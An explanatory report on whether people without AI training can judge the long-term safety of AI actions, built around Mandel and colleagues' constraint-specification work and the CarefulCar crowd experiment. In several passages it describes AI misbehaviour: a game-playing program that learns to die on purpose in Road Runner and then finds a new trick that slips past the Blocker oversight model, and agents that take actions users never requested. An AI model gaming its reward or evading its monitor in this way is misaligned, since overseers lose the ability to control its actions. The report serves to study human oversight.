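# Whether people without AI expertise can judge the long-term safety of AI behaviour

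## What people are asked to judge

An AI system that acts on its own, such as a self-driving car or a tutoring program that picks a pupil's next hint, can do harm by taking an action at the wrong moment. One common safeguard is a set of constraints, which are rules about the situations in which the system may take an action. Deciding on and writing these rules is called constraint specification, and it has traditionally been done by people trained both in AI and in the field where the system operates. In *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020) studied whether a crowd without AI training could do it instead. Earlier AI researchers had doubted that such people could tell which actions would prove harmful in the long run. How serious those doubts are depends a good deal on what the crowd has to judge.

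### Why the rules come first

Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train systems that act, works by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that, without prior knowledge, such a program usually learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalised. Even then, penalties may not be enough. In simple Atari video games, the researchers declared certain outcomes catastrophic and trained a program with heavy penalties for causing them, but nobody blocked its actions. Its rate of catastrophes never settled at zero. In Pong, the program kept forgetting to avoid the forbidden zone and had to re-enter it from time to time to learn again. The software is old, but the first problem also applies to newer programs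 that learn this way, so penalties alone cannot prevent all harm.

A simulator looks like the way out, since the system can make its mistakes in a copy of the world. Mandel and colleagues reply that safety would then require a near-perfect simulator, which most real applications lack. For physical machines this is a little too strong. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, agree that no simulator is perfect and that a program can score well by exploiting a simulator's errors. They also report that programs trained in simulation have walked four-legged robots over difficult ground and beaten human champions at drone racing, and that good transfer does not take an exact copy. (A guarantee against harm is of course a stricter demand than good performance.)

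People are much harder to simulate than terrain. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of how closely their behaviour and ratings matched those of humans, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and the service program succeeded more often with them than with real people. A tutor or chatbot tested this way has therefore been tested on users who are easier to serve than its real ones will be.

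People still write rules in advance, and this work has spread well beyond laboratories now that software agents send email, spend money and delete files. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) distinguish rules that a product's maker applies to all users from rules that each user sets. In the five commercial agents they examined, users often had to either approve actions one by one or leave the review to a language model they could barely inspect or control.

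Deciding in advance what an AI agent may do is evidently a different task from deciding when an action comes up, and people may avoid the first when they can. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Before the day began, 35 of them set rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up, and they then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that reached them. The study is a single-author preprint, and the simulation lasted about eleven minutes. It also measured whether actions were authorised, not whether they were harmful,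 and some unrequested actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance, would do little harm.

### States, actions and the true constraint

Mandel and colleagues use the vocabulary of Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with a probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that the system may or may not know. In a tutoring program, the state might be a pupil's last few answers and the action might be a particular hint.

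They then suppose a function *C*(*s*, *a*) that is true if and only if action *a* is not harmful in state *s*. The system does not have this function. People supply an approximation, *Ĉ*(*s*, *a*), and the system takes only actions for which *Ĉ* is true. People can build *Ĉ* by answering yes or no for each state-action pair, or by writing rules that cover many pairs.

Nobody else can look *C* up either, so every experiment that scores human judges needs a reference standard, a set of answers that stands in for *C*. The designer of a game can compute these answers, but in teaching or conversation they usually come from other people, often specialists, and a judge's score then measures agreement with those people.

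### Three readings of a harmful action

The definition of *C* leaves open how soon the harm has to come. Mandel and colleagues distinguish three readings:

- **Immediate:** the action is harmful if and only if an unsafe outcome follows at once.
- **Next action:** it is harmful if and only if an unsafe outcome occurs before the system next reaches a state where it has more than one action to choose from.
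- **Long term:** it is harmful if and only if every possible sequence of later states and actions leads to an unsafe outcome.

Their example is a self-driving car that avoids an obstacle by stopping suddenly on a motorway. Seconds later the cars behind run into it, and nothing it does after braking can prevent the crash. The braking is harmful only on the long-term reading. It is safe on the immediate reading, and also on the next-action reading because the car still had choices before the crash, though none could prevent it. These two readings differ if the car instead turns onto a road without exits that carries it straight into a barrier. That turn is harmful on the next-action reading but not on the immediate one.

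In the deterministic case, where each action has exactly one result, the long-term reading has a compact recursive form. Write *f*(*s*, *a*) for the state that follows when the system takes *a* in *s*. Then:

*C*(*s*, *a*) is true if and only if taking action *a* in state *s* causes no harm now and leads to a state, *f*(*s*, *a*), in which *C* is true for at least one action *a′*.

If the task ends with *a*, only condition (i) applies. One works backwards to judge each action. Just after the car has stopped, every available action ends in a crash, so they all fail (i). Braking caused no harm when it happened, so it passes (i), but it fails (ii) because it leaves no safe action. If the only alternative to braking was to hit the obstacle, then the car had no safe action at that point either, and the mistake came earlier, perhaps in its choice of speed. Saunders and colleagues call this kind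 of disaster non-local because nobody can avert it just before it happens. In Pong, the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the lost point.

Control engineers make the same distinction. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to the field, distinguishes states that only satisfy the constraints now from states in which the system can keep satisfying them. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies the idea to conversation. In its example, a chatbot helping a child prepare food recommends taking a bowl. The advice is harmless in itself, but the child then puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The safe reply would have specified a microwave-safe bowl. Because the harm depends on the child's choice, someone judging the reply has to predict what the child will do as well as what the chatbot will do.

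Chance makes the long-term reading harder to define. On the literal wording above, an action is harmful only if every possible future ends badly, so a manoeuvre with a 99% chance of a crash would not count as harmful. Mandel and colleagues say they use absolute terms for clarity and people probably apply a weaker definition. At the other extreme, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) treats a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has some chance, however small, of leading to an unsafe state. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use an intermediate definition, under which a state is acceptable if some way of acting avoids failure with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the next *T* steps. Someone has to choose *δ* and *T*, and it is hard to see how training in AI could settle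 how much risk is too much.

The choice of reading need not affect what the system does if the system has a correct model of how its surroundings respond. People can then supply only immediate constraints ("no collisions"), and a planning program can work backwards from them to find that the sudden stop leads to a crash. Without such a model, the program brakes because the immediate constraints permit it, and a crash becomes unavoidable. Mandel and colleagues think real systems usually lack such a model. Whoever writes the constraint then has to supply the foresight, so it matters whether lay people look ahead. Designers can ask about one action in one situation if people consider later harm unprompted, but must ask about whole sequences of actions if people mark only immediate harm.

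That equivalence under a known model is partly theoretical. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that safety computations that divide the possible states into a grid grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 grid points per dimension, three dimensions give a million cells and six give a trillion. But a machine can sometimes learn the missing model. Eisele and colleagues trained a program to avoid both failures and any region where its learned model was uncertain. On two simulated tasks, a cart that balances a pole and a walking figure, it failed at least a hundred times less often during training than established methods. The researchers still had to define failure for the program. A fall is easy to define, but deciding what counts as failure for a tutor or a chatbot is a large part of the judges' task.

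### Precision before recall

Two measures describe how well *Ĉ* matches *C*. Precision is the share of the actions marked safe that really are safe. Recall is the share of the really safe actions that the judge marks safe. Take 100 state-action pairs, of which 60 are safe and 40 harmful, and two judges:

| | Marked safe | Of these, really safe | Precision | Recall | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
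| Judge A | 50 | 45 | 90% | 75% | 80 |
| Judge B | 20 | 20 | 100% | 33% | 60 |

Judge A gives more correct answers and would be the better choice for most labelling work. Mandel and colleagues would prefer B, because a machine will act on the answers. Each of A's five wrong permissions allows the system to take a harmful action, and to repeat it whenever the situation recurs. B's 40 wrong refusals make the system less useful but don't allow any harm.

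Precision is easy to inflate, since a judge who approves only one obviously safe pair scores 100%. Mandel and colleagues therefore count the pairs marked safe as a secondary measure. Precision also means little without the base rate. Approving everything in the example above gives a precision of 60%, but it would give 95% if 95 of the 100 pairs were safe.

Putting precision first also assumes that refusing an action is harmless. This seems fair for a tutor that withholds a hint, but much less so for a car in moving traffic. A judge who forbids the car every action does not protect anyone, because, as Mandel and colleagues observe, pressing no pedal is also a choice.

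### Who is judging

"Expert" is ambiguous in this debate. An AI expert has training in building or studying AI systems and may know little about the field in which a system is used. A domain expert is a specialist in that field, such as a teacher or a doctor. A stakeholder is anyone the system's behaviour affects. In this report, a lay judge is a person without formal training in AI who is asked whether a system's action is safe.

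The categories overlap. A teacher who reviews a tutoring program's hints is a domain expert but a lay judge of AI, and the pupil is both a stakeholder and a lay judge. A crowd worker, who is paid per small task on an online platform, may be only a lay judge. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) sorts knowledge more finely, by kind (formal, instrumental or practical, and personal) and by subject (machine learning, the field the data come from, or the setting in which people encounter the system). A pupil who knows from experience which hints are confusing has personal knowledge that an AI expert may lack.

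The knowledge a judgement requires varies from case to case. *Let's Keep It Safe* (2019), an earlier version of Mandel and colleagues' work, gives the example of a system that books a band known for explicit lyrics for a child's birthday party. People can see the problem without training in child psychology or programming. A teacher seems better placed to judge whether a hint will mislead a pupil three exercises later, and AI training would not obviously help. A finding that lay judges do badly on some task therefore does not show that AI experts would do better.

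### How long is long-term?

In the recursive definition, "long-term" covers the remaining steps of one task, which take seconds on the motorway and perhaps minutes in a lesson. People also use the term to mean months in a user's life. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), on emotional harm from AI systems, treats the effects of one exchange, several exchanges and prolonged use as different in kind. It warns that users may not notice the effects of prolonged use, such as a slow shift in their opinions or emotional judgement. The term can also mean decades in the life of a society. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that harm to individuals and society can build up through daily use across many connected systems. Their position paper proposes mechanisms to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful.

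*C*(*s*, *a*) suits the shortest of these scales. It could cover months if the state included a user's whole history, but a judge who sees a single reply does not see that history, and each reply may look harmless by itself. Over decades there may be no particular action to forbid. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) treats human interaction and the broader systems around an AI as separate layers of evaluation, and notes that some effects on users appear only over time. Foreseeing a crash three moves ahead is little evidence that a person, AI expert or not, can foresee how a year of use will affect someone.

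Mandel and colleagues further restrict their subject to harm that arises directly from a particular action, such as an offensive remark, and they assume that the task itself is fit for automation. They give the example of self-driving lorries putting professional drivers out of work, which this scope excludes. Such job losses can occur even if every lane change and stop is safe on all three readings.

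## The argument that lay judgement is inadequate, and its sources

Mandel and colleagues note in their introduction that past AI work has questioned whether people "without any formal expertise" can judge the long-term safety of real-world AI behaviour. They call this "a legitimate concern" and add that constraints for a complex real-world setting can be hard to define and that mistakes can be serious. A rule that is too loose may permit extremely harmful behaviour, and one that is too strict may leave the system unable to do its job. In much of the paper, they try to help lay people do this work well enough anyway.

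The doubt in this sentence applies only to people without "any formal expertise", a smaller group than the "non-AI experts" whom Mandel and colleagues want to involve. Teachers, for example, are non-AI experts, but they have formal expertise in teaching.

The two publications cited for the claim about past work, one about driverless cars and one about video games, do not quite support it as worded.

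### What the two cited works say

*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) replies to common criticisms of the researchers' own project, the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash and collected some 40 million decisions. Under the heading "The citizens are too naïve", it responds to a critic who asks whether it is dangerous, or even irresponsible, to consult lay people whose answers may be biased or ill-informed.

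They agree that policy experts, not a referendum, should regulate ethical trade-offs, but they think those experts will serve the public better if they know what citizens prefer. The experts can use these preferences to break a tie when they disagree among themselves. If the experts decide against the public, they can expect friction and prepare to justify their choice.

Awad and colleagues report, and partly share, a doubt about whether lay people should settle moral trade-offs. This doubt is not about whether lay people can foresee harm, which the Moral Machine could not have tested. Each dilemma shows who will die if the car stays on course and who will die if it swerves, so visitors have nothing to predict. Awad and colleagues do not want AI researchers to decide instead. They observe that people now expect computer scientists to say how machines should resolve moral trade-offs, although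 computer scientists have not always had relevant training.

In the other publication, Saunders and colleagues found that their game-playing programs never quite stopped causing catastrophes when penalties were the only deterrent. They had a person watch the program play, block each catastrophic action and substitute a safe one. After about four and a half hours, a second program, the Blocker, learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

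Saunders and colleagues do not discuss lay people, and two of them did the watching in their experiments. Their closest point to a reason for doubting lay judgement concerns non-local catastrophes, which nobody can avert just before they happen. They say that preventing these takes much more understanding of the environment than preventing locally avoidable catastrophes, where a last-moment correction is enough. Their experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes, such as a Pong paddle moving into a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. They add that the person watching needed no skill at the game and only had to recognise that a catastrophe was imminent and choose an action that averted it.

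If anything, this suggests that a lay person could have done the job. Saunders and colleagues are generally optimistic about human oversight. They describe it as the only way, as of 2017, to avoid all accidents in complex real-world settings, and they think that operators watching in real time could have prevented the offensive tweets of Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

The paper by Saunders and colleagues supports one part of the doubt, that long-range harm takes more knowledge to prevent, but it offers no evidence about who has that knowledge. Mandel and colleagues describe it more accurately in their review of related work, saying that it leaves open how effective humans are at avoiding long-term harm. That question is untested, and it concerns people in general. Awad and colleagues support the doubt only if "long-term safety" is read loosely, and Saunders and colleagues only if "people without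 any formal expertise" is. The concern may still be legitimate, but it needs support from something other than these two papers.

### A wider doubt about human judges

Other AI researchers had by then expressed a similar worry at greater length, though not about lay people in particular. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) ask whether people are good enough judges. They discuss training AI systems on people's answers to questions about which action or outcome is better, so poor answers would produce poorly trained systems. They expect some poor answers, both because people are biased and because some questions are too hard. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may depend on details of both medicine and law, and some questions draw on so many specialisms that no single person could answer them. Others, such as how to design the best transit system,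 may take more thought than anyone can give.

One remedy they consider is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They suspect that if the judge is good enough, the arguments will correct the judge's mistakes, and that otherwise the debaters will win by exploiting those mistakes. They do not know whether people meet this threshold, and they admit that its existence is only an intuition.

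Irving and Askell also tried a few informal debates with human debaters, one of whom had to lie. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected it but never noticed, so they let the judge ask questions in the next debate. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a lay judge can fail for reasons that a better procedure might remove.

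Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from the more hopeful assumption that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They therefore propose training AI systems on people's ratings of outcomes. They compare this to the mathematical problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponentially long in the worst case with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed one. People who rate outcomes also don't have to work out which of the system's many actions led to the result, because the training algorithm handles this task, known as the credit assignment problem.

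Someone who specifies constraints gets no such help. The constraint has to be in place before the system acts, when there is no outcome to rate, so the judge has to predict the action's later results. Leike and colleagues also note that their assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be no easier than finding it. "Is this action safe here?" is a question of this kind. They say checking is easier again if the answer has to come with an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This gives designers a reason to ask judges for explanations, whoever the judges are.

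Even when people judge outcomes, Leike and colleagues expect them to reach a limit. They say that unaided humans cannot adequately rate things like machine code, a folded protein, or actions with delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. They propose giving the user AI assistants, trained on simpler tasks, to help with parts of the evaluation. This may work, but only if the parts cover everything that matters, because the system being trained may go wrong in any respect that nobody assessed. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate.

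Leike has returned to the subject in talks about language models. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he says that developers can still pay people to answer the questions used in training, but that the questions will eventually become too hard. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argues that if a language model wrote an entire code base, people would find it very difficult to check reliably, because they are not good at finding all the bugs in code. As evidence, he cites the amount of buggy code that already exists, much of which professional programmers wrote and reviewed.

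These doubts apply to human judges in general. They might justify giving judges better tools or more time, but on their own they give no reason to replace a lay judge with an AI expert.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out a complete argument against lay judges. Put together from what they do say, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether an action is harmful in the long run depends on how its surroundings respond.
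2. To judge the action, a person has to know how they respond.
3. People without formal expertise do not know this.
4. Mistakes are costly, whether the resulting rule is too loose or too strict.

The argument is meant to show that lay people should not specify constraints, but these four premises are not enough. It also requires a fifth premise, that somebody else is available who would judge better, which is about as contestable as the third.

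### How much a judge has to foresee

On the long-term reading of harm, the first premise is true more or less by definition. But a harm can be delayed without being hard to foresee. In the 2019 version of their work, Mandel and colleagues argue that for many AI problems one does not need to be an expert to recognise that a system is about to do something unsafe. With the explicit band at the child's party, the harm may come weeks after the booking, and people can still see it coming because they know what bands do at parties. (Strictly speaking, someone could cancel the band, so the booking would not count as harmful on the long-term reading.)

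In Pong, by contrast, the decisive error may come only seconds before the lost point, but a person who does not know the game well would probably miss it. Familiarity with the setting may therefore matter more than how long the harm takes to arrive. This makes it hard to generalise about lay people and "long-term" safety, since different people are familiar with different things.

The second premise is too strong. A judge who doesn't know how the surroundings will respond to an action can still reject it. If people rejected every action whose consequences they could not foresee, their ignorance would lower recall but not precision, so the system would do less without doing more harm. The danger comes from judges who approve an action because they wrongly believe its consequences are clear. The argument therefore holds only if lay people fail to notice what they do not know. That may well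 be true in some fields, but it differs from the third premise, and neither work that Mandel and colleagues cite tests it.

The proposal is to use a crowd rather than a single lay judge, which may also make up for some ignorance. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If 11 judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each judge has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. The theorem is of little use when errors are not independent. If everyone in the crowd believes that stopping is always the safest thing a car can do, a hundred more votes will not correct the mistake.

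### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the field

The third premise is unclear about what kind of expertise lay people lack. The malpractice example requires knowledge of medicine and law, and predicting the effects of a new gene requires knowledge of ecology. It is not obvious that knowing how to build an AI system would help in either case, or in the example of the teacher and the hint.

The recursive definition of harm gives a reason for this. The judge has to know what situation the action leads to and whether a safe action remains, but does not have to predict what the system will choose there, because the constraints will block the harmful choices. Mandel and colleagues accordingly make no assumptions about the algorithm by which the system selects its actions. (This works only if the later constraints are correct too. A single wrong permission further along can undo a sound judgement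 made earlier.)

Knowledge of AI matters more when people write general rules. Road Runner, another of the Atari games that Saunders and colleagues used, shows why. The player controls a bird that runs from a coyote, and the researchers defined losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. AI researchers already knew that programs trained by trial and error tend to learn to die at a precise moment in this game, which lets them repeat part of the first level and score more than they would on the second. Saunders and colleagues remark that a human player would never get stuck in this habit. A lay judge might therefore not think to forbid it, whereas an AI expert knows that such programs tend to exploit loopholes.

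This is probably the best case for AI expertise in the two cited works, but the expertise was not enough. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of the trick, but after 16 million frames the program found another, in which it moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because this position looked so different from the others. Deaths rose almost to the level of a program with no oversight.

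AI experts have another advantage, which is that they can write constraints in the specialised programming languages traditionally used for them, such as LISP. Most teachers and doctors cannot, but this skill is easier to do without because it is needed only to express a judgement already made. A better interface could remove the need for it, and Mandel and colleagues built one. An interface helps less with deciding what a general rule should contain. A rule that covers arbitrary situations and actions requires a comprehensive understanding of both, which Mandel and colleagues call "very challenging even for AI experts".

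There are further reasons to doubt that experts have the missing knowledge. Awad and colleagues note that even the people who programmed an intelligent machine may not understand how it reaches a decision, and that a machine which keeps learning may change faster than people can regulate it. They also discuss the Collingridge dilemma, which applies to every new technology. Early on, regulators cannot easily predict what a rule will do, and by the time they can, the technology is already widely used. Specialists in the field where an AI is used can also be wrong. Mandel and colleagues give the example of nutrition, where scientific understanding has changed considerably over several decades, and contrast it with mathematics, where a tutoring program should never have to teach anything false.

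Irving and Askell add that expertise often does not transfer between subjects, and that expert political forecasters may even do worse than non-experts. But they also cite evidence that expertise in a field reduces bias.

An ecologist is presumably still better than a randomly chosen crowd worker at predicting what a new gene will do to a wetland. But that advantage comes from knowing about wetlands, and the ecologist may have no more expertise in AI than the crowd worker. The third premise is plausible if it means that people often cannot foresee what will happen in a field they don't know, but much less plausible if it means that they need training in AI. The exception is when they have to anticipate how a program will exploit a rule.

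### Rules that are too loose or too strict

The fourth premise, that both kinds of mistake do harm, is correct. Mandel and colleagues saw an example of excessive strictness in the educational game that they later used as a test. The researchers who worked on the game first allowed each new hint only in the exact situation for which an education specialist had written it. Results were poor, probably because the rule constrained the system too much, according to the 2019 version. Researchers and specialists had devised the rule together, so lay people are not the only ones who can be too strict.

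A rule that is too strict is also easier to correct than one that is too loose. Saunders and colleagues had the Blocker stop every action whose estimated chance of catastrophe exceeded a threshold. They describe starting with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker also stops many safe actions, and raising it gradually until the program can learn the game. People who start with too strict a rule lose some time before they loosen it, whereas those who start with too loose a rule learn of the mistake when the harm occurs.

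Irving and Askell believe that doing nothing and gathering more information is usually a safe fallback. They make an exception for cases like brake failure, where the driver must dodge left or right and has no time to deliberate. When waiting is possible, the serious harm that a wrong permission could cause is a reason to want cautious judges. Someone with no formal training can be more cautious than an expert who is confident in a mistaken theory.

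### Predictions and choices of value

So far the argument has treated the judgement as a prediction, which is either right or wrong. Much of it is usually also a decision about what to count as harm, or about whose harm to accept. Awad and colleagues give an example that separates the two. Suppose that conventional cars kill 100 people, 80 of them passengers and 20 of them cyclists. Two programs for driverless cars would each reduce the total to 20:

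| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Estimating these numbers takes engineering and statistics, and a public poll would be a bad way to do it. But once the numbers are known, those disciplines cannot settle whether 15 passengers should die for five cyclists or one passenger for 19 cyclists. Awad and colleagues would leave that decision to policy experts who know what the public prefers. Someone could reject this view about who has the authority to decide and still agree with them that lay answers are often ill-informed.

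Few real cases separate neatly into questions of fact and questions of value. Irving and Askell say that values are bound up with many facts about the world, and that one cannot cleanly divide the two when building a learning system. Mandel and colleagues give the example of deciding when to reopen an economy during a pandemic. Most people would want whatever causes the least harm, but they would first have to agree on how to weigh economic losses against a risk to human lives. An epidemiologist can estimate the deaths, and business owners will know something about the losses, but no specialist's training determines how to weigh one against the other.

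The case against lay judges is weaker on questions of value, where it is unclear what they would be inadequate at. There is also a case against leaving everything to AI experts. According to the 2019 version, the experts who write constraints are a small group and may not share the general public's values or perspectives. Mandel and colleagues add in the 2020 paper that a small group of powerful AI companies and developers has so far made such decisions, and that developers may marginalise other people's opinions without intending to.

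The most direct reply to the doubt about people without formal expertise comes from design justice, an approach that Mandel and colleagues take from Sasha Costanza-Chock. On their account, every member of a community is an expert "based on their own lived experience" and should have an equal voice, and the designer should act as a facilitator rather than an expert who puts his or her own agenda first. Mandel and colleagues contrast the doubt with this view.

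Irving and Askell give an argument that supports part of it. In a trust game, one person hands over money and a second decides how much of it to return. The right amount may depend on the customs of the community, and an experimenter could perhaps discover it by asking previous players how much the second person should return. An outsider could not work it out alone, however much training in AI they had. The same could hold for what counts as an insulting remark or a humiliating hint. In these cases the people affected know something that the experts do not, so leaving them out would lose information.

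But lived experience does not cover everything that a constraint may depend on. Pupils know which hints confuse them today but may not know which will hold them back next year. Drivers have long experience of roads, but few have experienced how traffic reacts when a machine brakes at the wrong moment. People can also have a right to a say in decisions about their own lives even if their forecasts are poor, so giving them an equal say does not show that they predict equally well. Design justice is stronger as an argument about that right than as an argument about accuracy.

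A worker hired on an online platform to judge hints for eight-year-olds may have no classroom experience, and brings neither a teacher's training nor a pupil's point of view. Mandel and colleagues think such workers are convenient where the right answer is fairly clear. In more controversial cases, they consider it vital that the people judging include real stakeholders, such as teachers, parents and community leaders.

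### Why experts are not a simple answer

Suppose that experts would nevertheless judge better. Somebody still has to find enough of them, and the calculation by Saunders and colleagues suggests that this could be difficult. They express the time *C* that a person must spend watching a program as

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

where *t* is the average time the person takes to process one observation, *N* is the number of labelled catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples, and *ρ* is the number of observations the person has to look at for each catastrophe among them. (For this purpose a catastrophe is an attempted one, which the person blocks.)

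In the Pong experiment, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120. Multiplied together, these come to about 15,900 seconds, or a little under four and a half hours. The total was this low because an untrained program kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once the program had learned to avoid the zone, *ρ* rose to around 100,000. Had the researchers started with a program that already behaved so well, the time would have been

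0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds,

or about 110 days. That is 110 days without sleep. At eight hours a day it comes to more than 330 working days, all for the simple rule that a paddle must stay away from the bottom of the screen.

The safer a system already is, the longer people have to wait for examples of what it must not do. The wait is even longer when catastrophes are rare and the surroundings are complicated. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to oversee a program for at least a year before it had reached every ledge in another Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*.

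These figures depend on the method and on the small neural networks of 2017. A classifier that had already learned much about images or text would presumably need fewer than 120 examples, and the time would fall in proportion. Saunders and colleagues suggest other ways to save time, such as making the program seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the program approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation. They also suggest recording why an action was catastrophic, which takes longer per label but might let the Blocker learn from fewer labels. Even so, a method that needs months of human attention is easier to staff from a large population than from a small profession. The 2019 version adds that experts who write constraints have less time to improve the AI system in other ways.

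Experts also make mistakes, as the same experiments show. After the Blocker failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues searched its 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting those they found, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005.

The AI researchers who made the original labels had chosen the definition of a catastrophe themselves, so they can hardly have lacked the relevant knowledge. Their mistakes more likely arose because anyone who makes thousands of quick decisions will get some wrong. Mandel and colleagues note that highly trained people also suffer from fatigue and inattention, so a system that collects judgements will need to check those of any specialists who might one day replace their crowd workers.

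This was one game, and programs that learn from labels can fail for other reasons, so the size of the improvement may not carry over. The researchers' method of finding the errors might. They reviewed recorded episodes and looked for frames where the Blocker's output differed from the human label, which took a small fraction of the time they had spent watching the game. This suggests that many lay people could supply the labels while a few experts examine the disputed ones, though Saunders and colleagues had no lay labels to test this on.

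## A game experiment on how far ahead lay people look

Mandel and colleagues tested which of the three readings of harm people use when nobody tells them which to use. They built a small video game called CarefulCar and asked 299 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether particular moves in it were safe.

The player steers a self-driving car along a grid of roads towards a goal. Hitting a roadblock destroys the car. One-way roads carry it along with no chance to turn, and ice patches spin it and send it off in a random direction. The car keeps moving even if the player presses nothing. Workers first played three practice levels, which introduced the basic rules, then the one-way roads, then the ice. They then saw eight situations, each with a proposed direction, and said whether it was safe for the car to go that way.

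Mandel and colleagues also varied who would suffer from a wrong answer. Many biologists think that evolution has made organisms largely self-interested, so people might reason better about harm to themselves than about harm to a stranger or a machine. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups. In the first, 104 workers expected a 20-cent bonus, which fell by five cents for each harmful move they called safe and rose by one cent for each safe move they called safe. In the second, 87 workers believed that their answers would change the next worker's bonus by the same amounts and that their own 20 cents were guaranteed. The researchers told them afterwards that this was untrue. For the remaining 108 workers, only a fictitious car could be harmed.

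### Six questions with a definite answer

Six of the eight questions involved no chance. The table gives the answer to "is it safe?" under each reading of harm, and the share of workers in each group who said yes.

| Where the move leads | Immediate | Next action | Long term | Own pay | Next worker's pay | Car only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: straight into a roadblock | No | No | No | 4% | 2% | 5% |
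| Q2: away from the goal, but clear of roadblocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Q3: onto a long one-way road that ends in a roadblock | Yes | No | No | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Q4: by one-way road to a square where every direction hits a roadblock | Yes | Yes | No | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| Q5: by one-way road to a square with one open exit, which leads to safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Q6: by one-way road to a square with one open exit, which leads to a square where every direction hits a roadblock | Yes | Yes | No | 40% | 51% | 42% |

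Mandel and colleagues predicted that the long-term reading would fit workers' answers best, and it did. In the three groups, 44%, 40% and 45% of workers gave exactly the answers that reading implies. The next-action reading matched the answers of 2%, 5% and 1%, and the immediate reading matched no one's.

The evidence against the two shorter readings is very strong. A worker who cared only about immediate harm would have approved the long road into a roadblock in question 3, and almost nobody did. A worker who looked only as far as the next choice would have approved question 4, and at most 6% did. The practice levels may have contributed a little, because having to reach a goal without crashing gets players into the habit of planning a route.

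But more than half of the workers in each group matched none of the three readings, and question 6 is the main reason. Suppose that a worker's answers to different questions were independent of one another. The expected share with all six answers right is then the product of the correct rates, which for the first group is

0.96 × 0.94 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.47.

For the other two groups, the products are 38% and 45%. All three products are close to the observed 44%, 40% and 45%. Without question 6, the products rise to 77% or 78%, so that question accounts for most of the shortfall.

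### One move further

Questions 5 and 6 both begin with a one-way road that takes the car to a square where two of the three directions are blocked and the third is another one-way road. In question 5 that second road leads to safety, but in question 6 it leads to a square where every direction ends in a crash. A worker who looks only as far as the first square will see an open exit and approve both moves. Only a worker who also follows the exit will tell them apart. Under the recursive definition of harm, the first worker checks that a harmless next action exists but not what that action leads to.

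Across the three groups, 92% of workers approved question 5 and 44% approved question 6. Many workers did look far enough, but a large minority seem to have stopped a move early. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the longer sequence was more mentally demanding and that the unfamiliar game may have been partly responsible. They report that the three groups did not differ significantly on question 6 (*p* = .31) and that the share of approvals was significantly below half in two of them. This is a weak test, because workers answering at random would approve half the time.

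For a machine that acts on the answers, the approvals matter most. On these six questions, between 75% and 79% of the workers' approvals were correct, depending on the group, and question 6 produced roughly four-fifths of the wrong ones. (A different mix of questions would of course give a different precision.)

The bonus rule gives a hint about what those workers were thinking. Suppose a worker in the first group believes that a move has a probability *p* of being harmful. Calling it unsafe changes nothing. Calling it safe earns one cent with probability 1 − *p* and costs five cents with probability *p*, which on average comes to

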